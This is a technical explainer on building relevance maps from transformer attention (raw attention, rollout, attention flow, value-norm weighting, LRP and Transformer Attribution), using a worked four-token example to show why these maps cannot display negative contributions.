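# Relevance maps from transformer attention for image and text tokens, and why they show only positive contributions

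## What a relevance map claims, with a small example

A relevance map is a set of scores, one for each piece of a model's input, meant to show how much that piece mattered to a single prediction. The map is usually drawn as a heatmap over a photograph or as a tint behind each word in a sentence. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting one: in high-stakes work, a user needs a correct label and also needs to know whether the model relied on meaningful evidence or on a shortcut in the background.

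Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image models, already contain attention weights that can be used to build such a map. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each piece of the input takes from every other piece. Several widely used methods combine the weights, sometimes with other information, into one score per piece, which is never negative. A word that counted against the prediction may therefore get a score near zero, like a word that did not matter, or a high score, like a word that counted in favour.

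### Tokens, layers and the score at the end

A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. It puts one extra token in front, the classification token or [CLS], which corresponds to no part of the picture. This token starts as a learned vector (a list of numbers), each layer adds information from the other tokens, and the model makes its prediction from the token's final state alone. Some models that take an image and a text together lay the two sets of tokens end to end, with a separator token, [SEP], between them. One of these is VisualBERT, which *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder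 Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses as a test case.

The tokens exchange information through attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer. A layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. These are i's attention weights. The layer then adds up the value vectors of all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

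A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the number of entries in a key. Row i of the attention matrix A gives the weight of each token's value in token i's output. "i attends to j" means that the entry in row i, column j is large. Every row sums to 1, and no entry is negative.

A layer runs this procedure several times in parallel with different learned matrices. Each run is called a head and has its own attention matrix. ViT-Base, the smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one image produces 144 matrices of 197 rows and 197 columns, or about 5.6 million attention weights. A relevance map must reduce these to 196 scores.

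The layer adds attention's output to the token's old vector through a skip connection, so the token keeps what it held before. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its own result, and normalisation steps keep the vectors at a steady scale. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a running sum to which every head and every feed-forward network adds something. A final learned matrix turns the sum into logits, raw scores that can be negative and that softmax can convert into probabilities. An image classifier has one logit per class, and a language model has one per word piece in its vocabulary.

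A relevance map explains one number, the target score, which the person making the map must choose. It is usually a class logit, but Eshghi and colleagues list other choices, such as the output of an object detector or the similarity between an image and a text prompt.

### Attention, relevance and signed contribution

An attention weight belongs to one head in one layer and gives the share of token j's value vector that goes into token i's update. Much of its appeal is that it can be read directly off the forward pass, but it doesn't measure what the value vector contains, so it can mislead about how much a token contributes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through the language model BERT and compared each attention weight with the length of the weighted vector that the token supplied. The separator [SEP], [CLS] and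 punctuation marks had large weights but supplied little, because their unweighted vectors were short. For [SEP], the weight and the length of the unweighted vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it.

Length has no sign either, so *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) adds direction. A token's contribution weight is its attention weight, times the length of its value vector relative to the layer's output, times the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine, and therefore the contribution weight, is negative when the value vector points against the output. In four language models, removing the tokens that ranked highest on this measure harmed predictions more than removing those with the most attention. The ranking used absolute values, so the test supports including direction but doesn't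 check whether the signs are right.

Stacking layers adds a further difficulty. After the first layer, the vector at a token's position already contains information from other tokens, so attention to a position in layer 10 is attention to all the information collected there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, give this mixing as their main reason for calling raw attention weights unreliable as explanations.

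Relevance, by contrast, is a score that a method assigns. The forward pass doesn't contain this score, and different methods give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, and that a map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

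Readers of a map mostly want to know how much a token raised or lowered the target score, which is its signed contribution. Measuring this requires a rule for what the score would have been otherwise. One rule is to remove the token, run the model again and subtract the new score from the old one. Another starts from the gradient, which is the change in the score per unit of change in an input, measured for a very small change. A gradient alone measures sensitivity, not contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments, where the capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor would gain more by putting the next dollar into the second. But if the investor put $100,000 into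 the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The method called gradient × input computes these amounts by multiplying each gradient by its input.

### Maps for one class and maps for any class

For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, a class-specific map for the "cat" logit should differ from the map for the "dog" logit. A class-agnostic map is the same for both because it depends only on the image and the model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, is class-agnostic because its formula doesn't include the class. They also find that several gradient methods are class-agnostic in practice, even though their formulas do include the class. The usual way to include the class,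 used in *There is More to Attention* (2025), is to multiply each attention value by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that value before combining the results.

A relevance map can be class-specific without being signed, though the two properties are easy to confuse. The cat map and the dog map can look completely different even if neither contains a negative number. In that case, each map shows where the support for its class lies, but neither can show that the dog's muzzle lowered the "cat" logit.

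### Four tokens, two layers

Suppose a model small enough to work by hand scores how well a caption fits a picture. This example shows how these quantities differ. The model has four tokens, each holding a single number instead of a vector: [CLS] holds 0, an image patch P holds 2, a caption word N that does not match the picture holds −1, and a separator S holds 0. There are two layers with one head each. A token's value is the number it holds, and each layer adds the attention-weighted values to the token's own number. The attention weights are fixed in advance. The target score is the final number at [CLS].

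In layer 1, S attends only to N, and every other token attends only to [CLS]. S becomes 0 + (−1) = −1. The other tokens add the value at [CLS], which is 0, so they don't change.

In layer 2, [CLS] attends 0.5 to P and 0.5 to S:

0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

The other tokens' attention in layer 2 makes no difference, because the score depends only on [CLS].

To find out where the 0.5 came from, write c, p, n and s for the starting numbers and repeat the steps. After layer 1, [CLS] holds 2c (its own number plus the one it attended to, which was also its own), P holds p + c, and S holds s + n. After layer 2:

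score = 2c + 0.5(p + c) + 0.5(s + n) = 2.5c + 0.5p + 0.5n + 0.5s

The coefficients are the gradients, and each token's contribution is its coefficient times its starting number.

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | Attention from [CLS] in layer 2 | Gradient | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| P (patch) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| N (mismatching word) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
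| S (separator) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, the whole score. Setting each value to 0 in turn gives the same contributions. The score rises to 1.0 without N, falls to −0.5 without P, and stays the same without S, which was already 0.

It is fair to call these the true contributions because the score is a linear function of the starting numbers. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for a linear model, removal, gradient × input and three other well-known methods give the same answer when zero stands for absence. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show more broadly that any method meeting three conditions must return gradient × input on a linear model, again with zero as the baseline. The method must divide the whole score among the inputs, give nothing to an input that has no effect, and, for a sum of two models, give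 the sum of their attributions.

The last layer's attention gives equal weight to P and S and none to N, although N was the only token that lowered the score and S contributed nothing of its own. The gradient is largest for [CLS], which contributed zero, and does not distinguish P from N. It is positive even for N, which is correct because raising N from −1 towards 0 would raise the score. For [CLS] in layer 2, the contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone are +2 for P and −1 for S, as multiples of the 0.5 that attention added there. The signs are right, but the negative weight goes to S, which only carried N's value, because the measure covers one layer at a time. A correct map has to trace the −0.5 back through S to N and keep its sign, and a method can do one without the other.

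If the model had a second logit, for "the caption does not fit", equal to minus the first, every contribution to it would have the opposite sign. N would contribute +0.5 and P −1.0, but a class-agnostic map would stay the same.

"S contributes nothing" is true of the number S started with, but deleting S from the sequence also removes the effect of N's −1, which reaches [CLS] only through S. The score would then be 1.0 if the other weights stayed the same, or 2.0 if the half of [CLS]'s attention that went to S moved to P. According to Sarpong and Commey, an attribution depends partly on how absence is defined, and even this small model allows more than one definition.

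### What the example leaves out

A real token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, so it has no sign by itself. Its effect on the target score depends on whether that vector, after all the matrices it passes through, points along or against the direction that raises the score. N's −1 represents a vector that points against that direction.

The example also omits feed-forward networks and normalisation. A feed-forward network is nonlinear, so the effect of two tokens together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own spread, so each part of the result depends on the whole vector. Ferrando and colleagues note that holding the spread constant lets one treat this step as linear, and many methods do so.

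The example's largest simplification is that it holds attention fixed. In a trained transformer the keys and queries come from the same vectors as the values, so changing N would also change how strongly S attends to it, and the score would no longer be linear in the starting numbers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) restores additivity by holding attention, and the corresponding selections inside the feed-forward networks, at the values they took on the actual input. Credit for the score can then be divided among the parts of the model and, in the end, among the input tokens, with a sign for each. But the paper also reports that when GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the one name that had not been repeated, parts of the first layer received high credit, and they received just as much on matched prompts without the task. Those parts added to the score as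 a constant would, but had little to do with how the model found the name.

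## Combining attention across heads and layers without gradients

The relevance map that requires the least computation uses a single layer. For an image classifier, it is the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention matrices averaged over the heads, with the entry for [CLS] itself removed and the remaining values arranged on the patch grid. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) attributes this map's wide use to its simplicity.

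But by the last layer the positions hold mixtures of tokens, as S held N's −1 in the four-token model. Trained models add another distortion because softmax makes every row sum to 1 even when no position holds anything useful to a head, and the excess attention tends to land on a few positions. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a team debugging a robot controller plotted the controller's attention over three camera images and found that 12 cells of the image grid received 31.9% of all image attention, which made the maps unreadable. After the team added spare tokens and a learned "sink" for the excess, the attention followed the objects and the grippers.

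By 2019, researchers were already disputing whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read text word by word. The networks they studied had one attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, and a search often found very different weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search chose weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model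 would produce them. They first tested equal weights, which worked almost as well on two news datasets, so those datasets could not settle the question. They then retrained the model with different random seeds to see how much attention normally varies. Next, they trained whole models to copy the original predictions using different, "adversarial" attention weights. This worked, though for most datasets the weights could not move as far as in the earlier search. Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. Trained weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but other weights can produce the same predictions. Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the network's internal states,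 each of which can draw on every word in the text. A deep transformer has the same problem at every layer after the first.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to undo the mixing by following attention back to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer, giving one matrix A per layer whose rows still sum to 1.

The next step accounts for the skip connection. If V holds the tokens' vectors as rows, Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's output as

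V + AV = (I + A)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of I + A sums to 2, so they divide by 2 and use 0.5A + 0.5I. Some later papers, such as Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, write rollout with plain I + A. The choice doesn't affect the map. Halving every entry in each of L layers divides the result by 2 to the power L, which is 4,096 for 12 layers, and leaves the ranking of the tokens as it was.

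Rollout then multiplies the matrices, with the last layer on the left:

R = (I + A_L) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁)

Entry (i, j) of the product of two matrices is the sum, over every intermediate position k, of the weight from i to k times the weight from k to j. Entry (i, j) of R is therefore a sum over all routes from token i at the top to token j at the bottom, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. The [CLS] row of R is the relevance map.

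*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies the procedure to an image transformer with 12 heads per layer. The patch scores in the [CLS] row form a 14 by 14 grid, which interpolation enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels. A final rescaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, which stretches even a nearly flat heatmap to full contrast.

For the four-token model, put the tokens in the order [CLS], P, N, S. In layer 2, [CLS] attends 0.5 to P and 0.5 to S, so its row of I + A₂ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Multiplying by I + A₁ combines the layer 1 rows of [CLS], P and S in those proportions:

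1 × (2, 0, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

P, N and S all get 0.5, although their contributions are +1.0, −0.5 and 0. In the half-and-half form, the same row is (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125).

Rollout improves on the last layer's attention here because it gives N a score by going through S, while the last layer gave N no weight. Its four scores equal the gradients from the earlier table because a token's value in this model is the number it holds. But rollout never uses the starting numbers, which the gradients must be multiplied by to get contributions. If N held +1 instead of −1, its contribution would change from −0.5 to +0.5, but the map would stay the same. No choice of attention weights could give N a negative score, because the identity and attention matrices have no negative entries, and adding and multiplying non-negative numbers never produces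 a negative one.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, uses the same graph of positions and weights but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest total flow that can run to it from [CLS] in the last layer. The flow through each pipe cannot exceed its capacity, and inflow must equal outflow at every position between [CLS] and the token.

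Rollout multiplies the weights along a single route, while flow takes the smallest one, because that weight limits how much the route can carry. With half-and-half weights, the route from [CLS] to P in the four-token model has weights 0.25 and 0.5, so rollout gives P 0.125 and flow gives it 0.25. N and S also get 0.25 under flow, so flow doesn't distinguish the three tokens either.

The amounts carried by different routes can't just be added, because two routes may share a pipe. Attention flow therefore uses a standard maximum-flow algorithm from graph theory, run separately for each input token. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema report that computation grows as d·n² for rollout and as the square of that, d²·n⁴, for flow. For ViT-Base, with 12 layers and 197 tokens, these expressions come to about 466,000 and 217 billion.

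### The experiments of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads. It read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key", not "cabinets". To measure the importance of each word, they replaced it with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the [CLS] row of each map, averaged over 2,000 test sentences.

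| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention does best in layer 1, where each position still holds its own token, and is almost useless by layer 3. Rollout and flow improve with depth. When the methods were compared with input gradients instead, the last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

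The advantage nearly disappeared on a pretrained model. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The spread between sentences was about 0.2, so differences this small mean little.

In one of the verb examples, the model correctly chose a singular verb for a sentence beginning "the article on" and ending in "large systems". Rollout and flow both gave high scores to "article" and to "systems", although "systems" is plural and, if anything, should favour the wrong verb. Because both words' scores are positive, a reader can't tell from the map that the words might support different verb forms.

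### What rollout leaves out

The formula (I + A)V already contains most of the simplifications. It applies attention directly to the tokens' vectors, whereas a real layer multiplies those vectors by a value matrix before applying attention and by an output matrix afterwards. A token with a large attention weight can therefore contribute almost nothing, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP]. *Focus Matters* (2026) compared attention with value vectors in the vision encoders of models that read images and text, and found that tokens with little attention can have a disproportionately large influence.

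The formula also omits the feed-forward networks and normalisation steps, and it gives the skip connection the same weight as attention in every layer. Multiplied out, the formula is a sum over routes through the layers. At each layer, a route either stays at the same position or takes one attention step, and each option has a weight of one half. In a 12-layer model, the average route takes six attention steps, and the route that takes none has a weight of only 1 in 4,096. Yet *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements on trained models in which tokens keep far more of their own content than they take from others.

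Averaging the heads hides differences between them. Suppose one head attends only to P and writes a large vector, and another attends only to S and writes a vector of zeros. The average gives P and S 0.5 each, even though S contributes nothing. Jo and colleagues argue that treating heads equally dilutes the ones that matter with those that don't. They weight the heads by gradients instead, so their method falls outside this section.

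Lastly, rollout is class-agnostic. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this limitation but uses rollout because it needs no gradient and stays closest to the model's own routing of information from patches to [CLS]. This is a fair reason to use rollout to study where information could have travelled, but a weaker reason to use it to explain a particular logit.

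### Why deep rollouts look uniform

Each row of the half-and-half rollout is one token's map, a set of weights over the input tokens that sums to 1. Multiplying by another layer replaces each row with a weighted average of all the rows. These averages combine the same rows with overlapping weights, so the rows become more alike with each layer.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, κ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. κ is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have no overlap. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients, and for one half-and-half layer with attention matrix A it is at most (1 + κ(A))/2. If every attention matrix had a κ of 0.5, each layer's κ would be at most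 0.75, and the whole rollout's κ would be at most about 0.03 after 12 layers and about 0.001 after 24.

They trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood and metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement. The models predicted about equally well at every depth, but κ fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, so every token in the deepest models had practically the same map. If a classifier that reads [CLS] had a κ this low, its [CLS] row would contain almost nothing specific to [CLS].

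Rows can be identical without being flat. If every token put all its weight on the same sink, κ would also be 0, but every map would show a single spike. The shape of the shared map depends on the attention the model has learned. Averaged over the test set, the map in these trained models was fairly even, and moving about 7 or 8% of its weight would have made it perfectly flat. In untrained models the figure was about 1%. The rows of the deep rollouts were therefore both nearly identical and fairly flat, though the theorem guarantees only that they become alike when κ is small.

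The network itself can keep its tokens distinct even when rollout blends them together. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, computed rollouts for DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers, and found a κ of 0.0022 for the average over 512 images. If attention worked as rollout describes, all the patches would end up with nearly the same vector. But DINOv2's patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and to estimate depth from one photograph, which would be impossible if they were interchangeable. Something that rollout omits or simplifies must keep them distinct: the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation or the learned weighting of the skip connection.

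*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) explains that skip connections slow the process because each one bypasses a layer, which shortens the chain of matrices. Multiplying the matrices from only a chosen range of layers shortens it further. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* estimated the relevance of image tokens more accurately this way than with either full rollout or the last layer alone.

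### Bringing in the value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues' repair, norm-weighted attention, replaces the weight α with the length of the vector that the token actually supplies:

‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ

Here x is the token's vector, Wᵛ and bᵛ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is the output matrix. With several heads, one adds their vectors before measuring the length, so a head whose vector is close to zero adds little to the result. Measuring length revealed a pattern in BERT that attention weights don't show: more common words tend to supply shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words through their vectors rather than its attention weights.

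These lengths can replace attention weights in a rollout. In layer 2 of the four-token model, P supplies [CLS] with 0.5 × 2 = 1 and S supplies −0.5, which has length 0.5. In layer 1, all of S's content came from N. With each token's own content included and each row scaled to sum to 1, the rollout gives P two thirds, N one third and S nothing. These proportions match the sizes of their contributions, which are +1.0, −0.5 and 0, but N's negative contribution still appears positive.

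The proportions can also be wrong. If S had started at +1, it would have cancelled the −1 from N, leaving S at 0 after layer 1. The true contributions of N and S would be −0.5 and +0.5, but both would score zero because the combined vector in layer 2 has length zero.

Modarressi and colleagues measured how much each repair helps, using BERT fine-tuned on three tasks: classifying sentiment (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). They compared each rollout with gradient × input, reduced to the length of each token's vector. Their method, GlobEnc, includes both of a layer's normalisation steps when computing vector lengths and estimates the strength of the skip connections from the model's actual vectors. The table shows average rank correlations.

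| What the rollout multiplies | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half skip | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured skip | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half skip | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured skip | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard rollout, in the first row, had almost no correlation with the gradient-based scores, and on sentiment the correlation was negative. Adding value vectors and adding a realistic skip connection each made a large difference. Adding only the first of the two normalisation steps brought the correlation on sentiment back down to −0.21, so including more of the network doesn't always help. The gradient-based scores are lengths, so a high correlation with them is evidence about the size of a method's scores but not their sign.

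Later methods built on the same decomposition reduce vectors to numbers at different stages. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) describes two of them. ALTI scores each token's contribution within a layer, then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX carries each token's share of the vectors through the model, so the direction of that share is still available at the last layer.

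## Weighting attention by gradients and propagated relevance

Measuring the length of value vectors corrects the size of a token's score, but the score still does not depend on the target logit. Transformer Attribution, which Chefer and colleagues proposed in 2020, multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but replaces each attention weight with the product of two numbers that both depend on the target logit. The first is the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. The second is the weight's relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules older than the transformer.

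### Splitting a score backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to know which pixels of an image supported a classifier's decision and which opposed it. Their procedure starts at the output, where the relevance equals the target score, and works down one layer at a time. Each neuron (one number inside the network) divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. A neuron's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. The total therefore stays the same in every layer, which is the conservation rule:

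target score = sum of relevance in any layer = sum of relevance over the inputs

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to an electric current that splits at every junction of a circuit but keeps the same total.

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed on the forward pass. If input j has activation aⱼ and reaches neuron k through the weight wⱼₖ, its share of k's relevance Rₖ is

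Rₖ × aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ

where the sum runs over all of k's inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, so that it holds 2, and its relevance is also 2. The inputs get 3 and −1.

In the four-token model with attention held fixed, the 0.5 at [CLS] consists of +1 from P and −0.5 from S, so P and S receive these amounts as relevance. All of S's content came from N, so its −0.5 passes on to N. The result is +1 for P, −0.5 for N and 0 for S. These values match the true contributions because the basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input in such a model. Ancona and colleagues, among others, showed the same equivalence for networks built from linear layers and ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

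Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the output, so an input that lowered the score appears to have raised it.

### The positive-only rule

When positive and negative contributions almost cancel, the basic rule divides by a number close to zero and the shares become very large. Bach and colleagues therefore also proposed a rule that separately distributes α times the neuron's relevance among the inputs that raised the neuron and −β times the relevance among those that lowered it, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. The table shows how four rules divide a relevance of 2 in the example above.

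| Rule | Input that contributed 3 | Input that contributed −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | +3 | −1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (positive-only) | +2 | 0 |
| By absolute size | +1.5 | +0.5 |

All four conserve the total, and they disagree about both inputs.

With α = 1 and β = 0, only the inputs that raised the neuron share its relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺

The superscript + denotes the clamp, which sets negative values to zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each contribution has the same sign as its weight, and clamping the weights removes every negative contribution. If the relevance at the output is positive, no score in an earlier layer can be negative.

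*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives this rule by comparing a neuron's inputs with a reference point at which its relevance is zero. The rule credits each input with the change in its contribution between the two. Shrinking the inputs that have positive weights and leaving the others unchanged gives the reference point. In the example, the first contribution shrinks from 3 to 1, where it balances the −1, so its credit is 2. The second input does not change, so its credit is zero. This zero results from the choice of reference point and does not mean that the input had no effect.

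Montavon and colleagues recommend the positive-only rule as the default for hidden layers because it is stable. When a prediction is uncertain, some inputs may contradict it, so they recommend switching to a rule that also assigns negative relevance, such as α = 2, β = 1.

### Ranking heads

LRP can stop before it reaches the input. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to find out which heads matter in a translation transformer. The model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 6 layers of 8 heads. They propagated relevance from the logit of the word the model chose down to the encoder layer they were studying. To get a head's relevance, they summed the relevance of its neurons, divided by the total for all heads in the layer, and averaged the result over every word the model generated on a development set.

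In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest. Many of these attended to the neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject. The most relevant head in the first layer attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon word. This head spread its attention fairly widely, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus would have missed it.

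A separate experiment supports the ranking. Voita and colleagues attached a trainable on–off gate to each head and penalised the model for every open gate. The gates on heads with recognisable roles were the last to close. An English–Russian model that kept only 10 of its 48 encoder heads lost just 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Rollout's plain average gives the 38 removed heads the same weight as the 10 that were kept.

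A head's relevance is a single number for the whole head, so it doesn't show which input tokens mattered. Chefer and colleagues use the relevance of the individual attention weights in the last layer as a map, which they call "partial LRP", but it has the same mixing problem as that layer's raw attention.

### Getting relevance through a transformer

Transformer Attribution sends relevance through every layer. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at all others, so the total is 1 whether the logit is large, small or negative. Unlike the scores in the original LRP, its scores are therefore not portions of the logit's value.

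The first obstacle is that transformers mostly use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through. A negative activation times a negative weight raises the neuron's value, but a rule that clamps activations and weights separately discards that contribution. Chefer and colleagues instead keep each pair of input and weight whose product is not negative. Take a neuron with inputs 2, −3 and 1 and weights 1, −1 and −2, which give contributions of 2, 3 and −2. Clamping activations and weights separately leaves only the first contribution, so the first input gets all the relevance. The pair rule gives the inputs 2/5, 3/5 and 0, while the basic rule gives them 2/3, 1 and −2/3.

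This handles layers with learned weights. For softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, the version of the method's code that Zilliz (2022) adapted passes the relevance on unchanged. Another gap, which Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP*, is that LRP methods for transformers had ignored the positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and so broke the conservation rule.

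A skip connection and the product of attention weights and values each combine two computed arrays of numbers, or tensors, instead of one tensor and a set of fixed weights. Both tensors need relevance. Chefer and colleagues give each entry its value, times the derivative of the output with respect to it, times the output's relevance divided by the output. For a skip connection that adds u and v, this is the basic rule again:

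Rᵘ = R × u / (u + v), Rᵛ = R × v / (u + v)

These shares always add up to R, as conservation requires, but each can be huge. In the paper's example, u = eᵃ and v = 1 − eᵃ, with a large. Their sum is 1, so with R = 1 the shares are also eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, or about 22,026 and −22,025 for a = 10. A map built from these numbers would be dominated by two quantities that nearly cancel. The positive-only rule avoids this because its shares lie between 0 and 1.

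Multiplication causes a different problem by doubling the total relevance. If the product 2 × 3 = 6 has a relevance of 1, the factor 2 receives 2 × 3 × 1/6 = 1, and so does the factor 3. Chefer and colleagues prove that the same happens with matrices, so attention weights and values each receive the full relevance. Voita and colleagues avoided this by dividing the relevance in proportion to the factors, which gives 2/5 and 3/5 in this example.

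One normalisation step deals with both problems. It rescales all of u's relevance by a common factor:

R̄ᵘ = Rᵘ × |ΣRᵘ| / (|ΣRᵘ| + |ΣRᵛ|) × ΣR / ΣRᵘ

and does the same for v. Each tensor ends up with a part of the incoming total that matches the absolute size of its own sum. For a matrix product the two sums are equal, so both tensors get half, and the code in Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (ViT) in PyTorch* simply divides them by 2. In the example with a = 10, each side of the skip connection ends up with about +0.5.

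The side with −22,025 has become positive because the last fraction in the formula divides by the tensor's own sum. When the incoming total is positive and that sum is negative, every entry in the tensor changes sign. Chefer and colleagues present a version of this as desirable because it keeps each tensor's total between 0 and the incoming total. This keeps the numbers small, but a branch that lowered the score overall then passes on positive relevance.

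### From relevance to a map

After the backward pass, each head in each layer has three tables of the same shape: its attention weights A, the gradients ∇A of the chosen logit with respect to those weights, and the relevance Rᴬ of those weights. The attention weights themselves drop out at this point. The method multiplies gradient and relevance entry by entry, clamps the products, averages them over the heads and adds the identity matrix for the skip connection:

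Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ Rᴬ)⁺

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The layers then combine exactly as in rollout:

C = Ā_L … Ā₂Ā₁

The [CLS] row of C is the relevance map. It converts to a heatmap over the image in the same way as a rollout map. For text, dropping the entries for [CLS] and the separators leaves one score per word piece.

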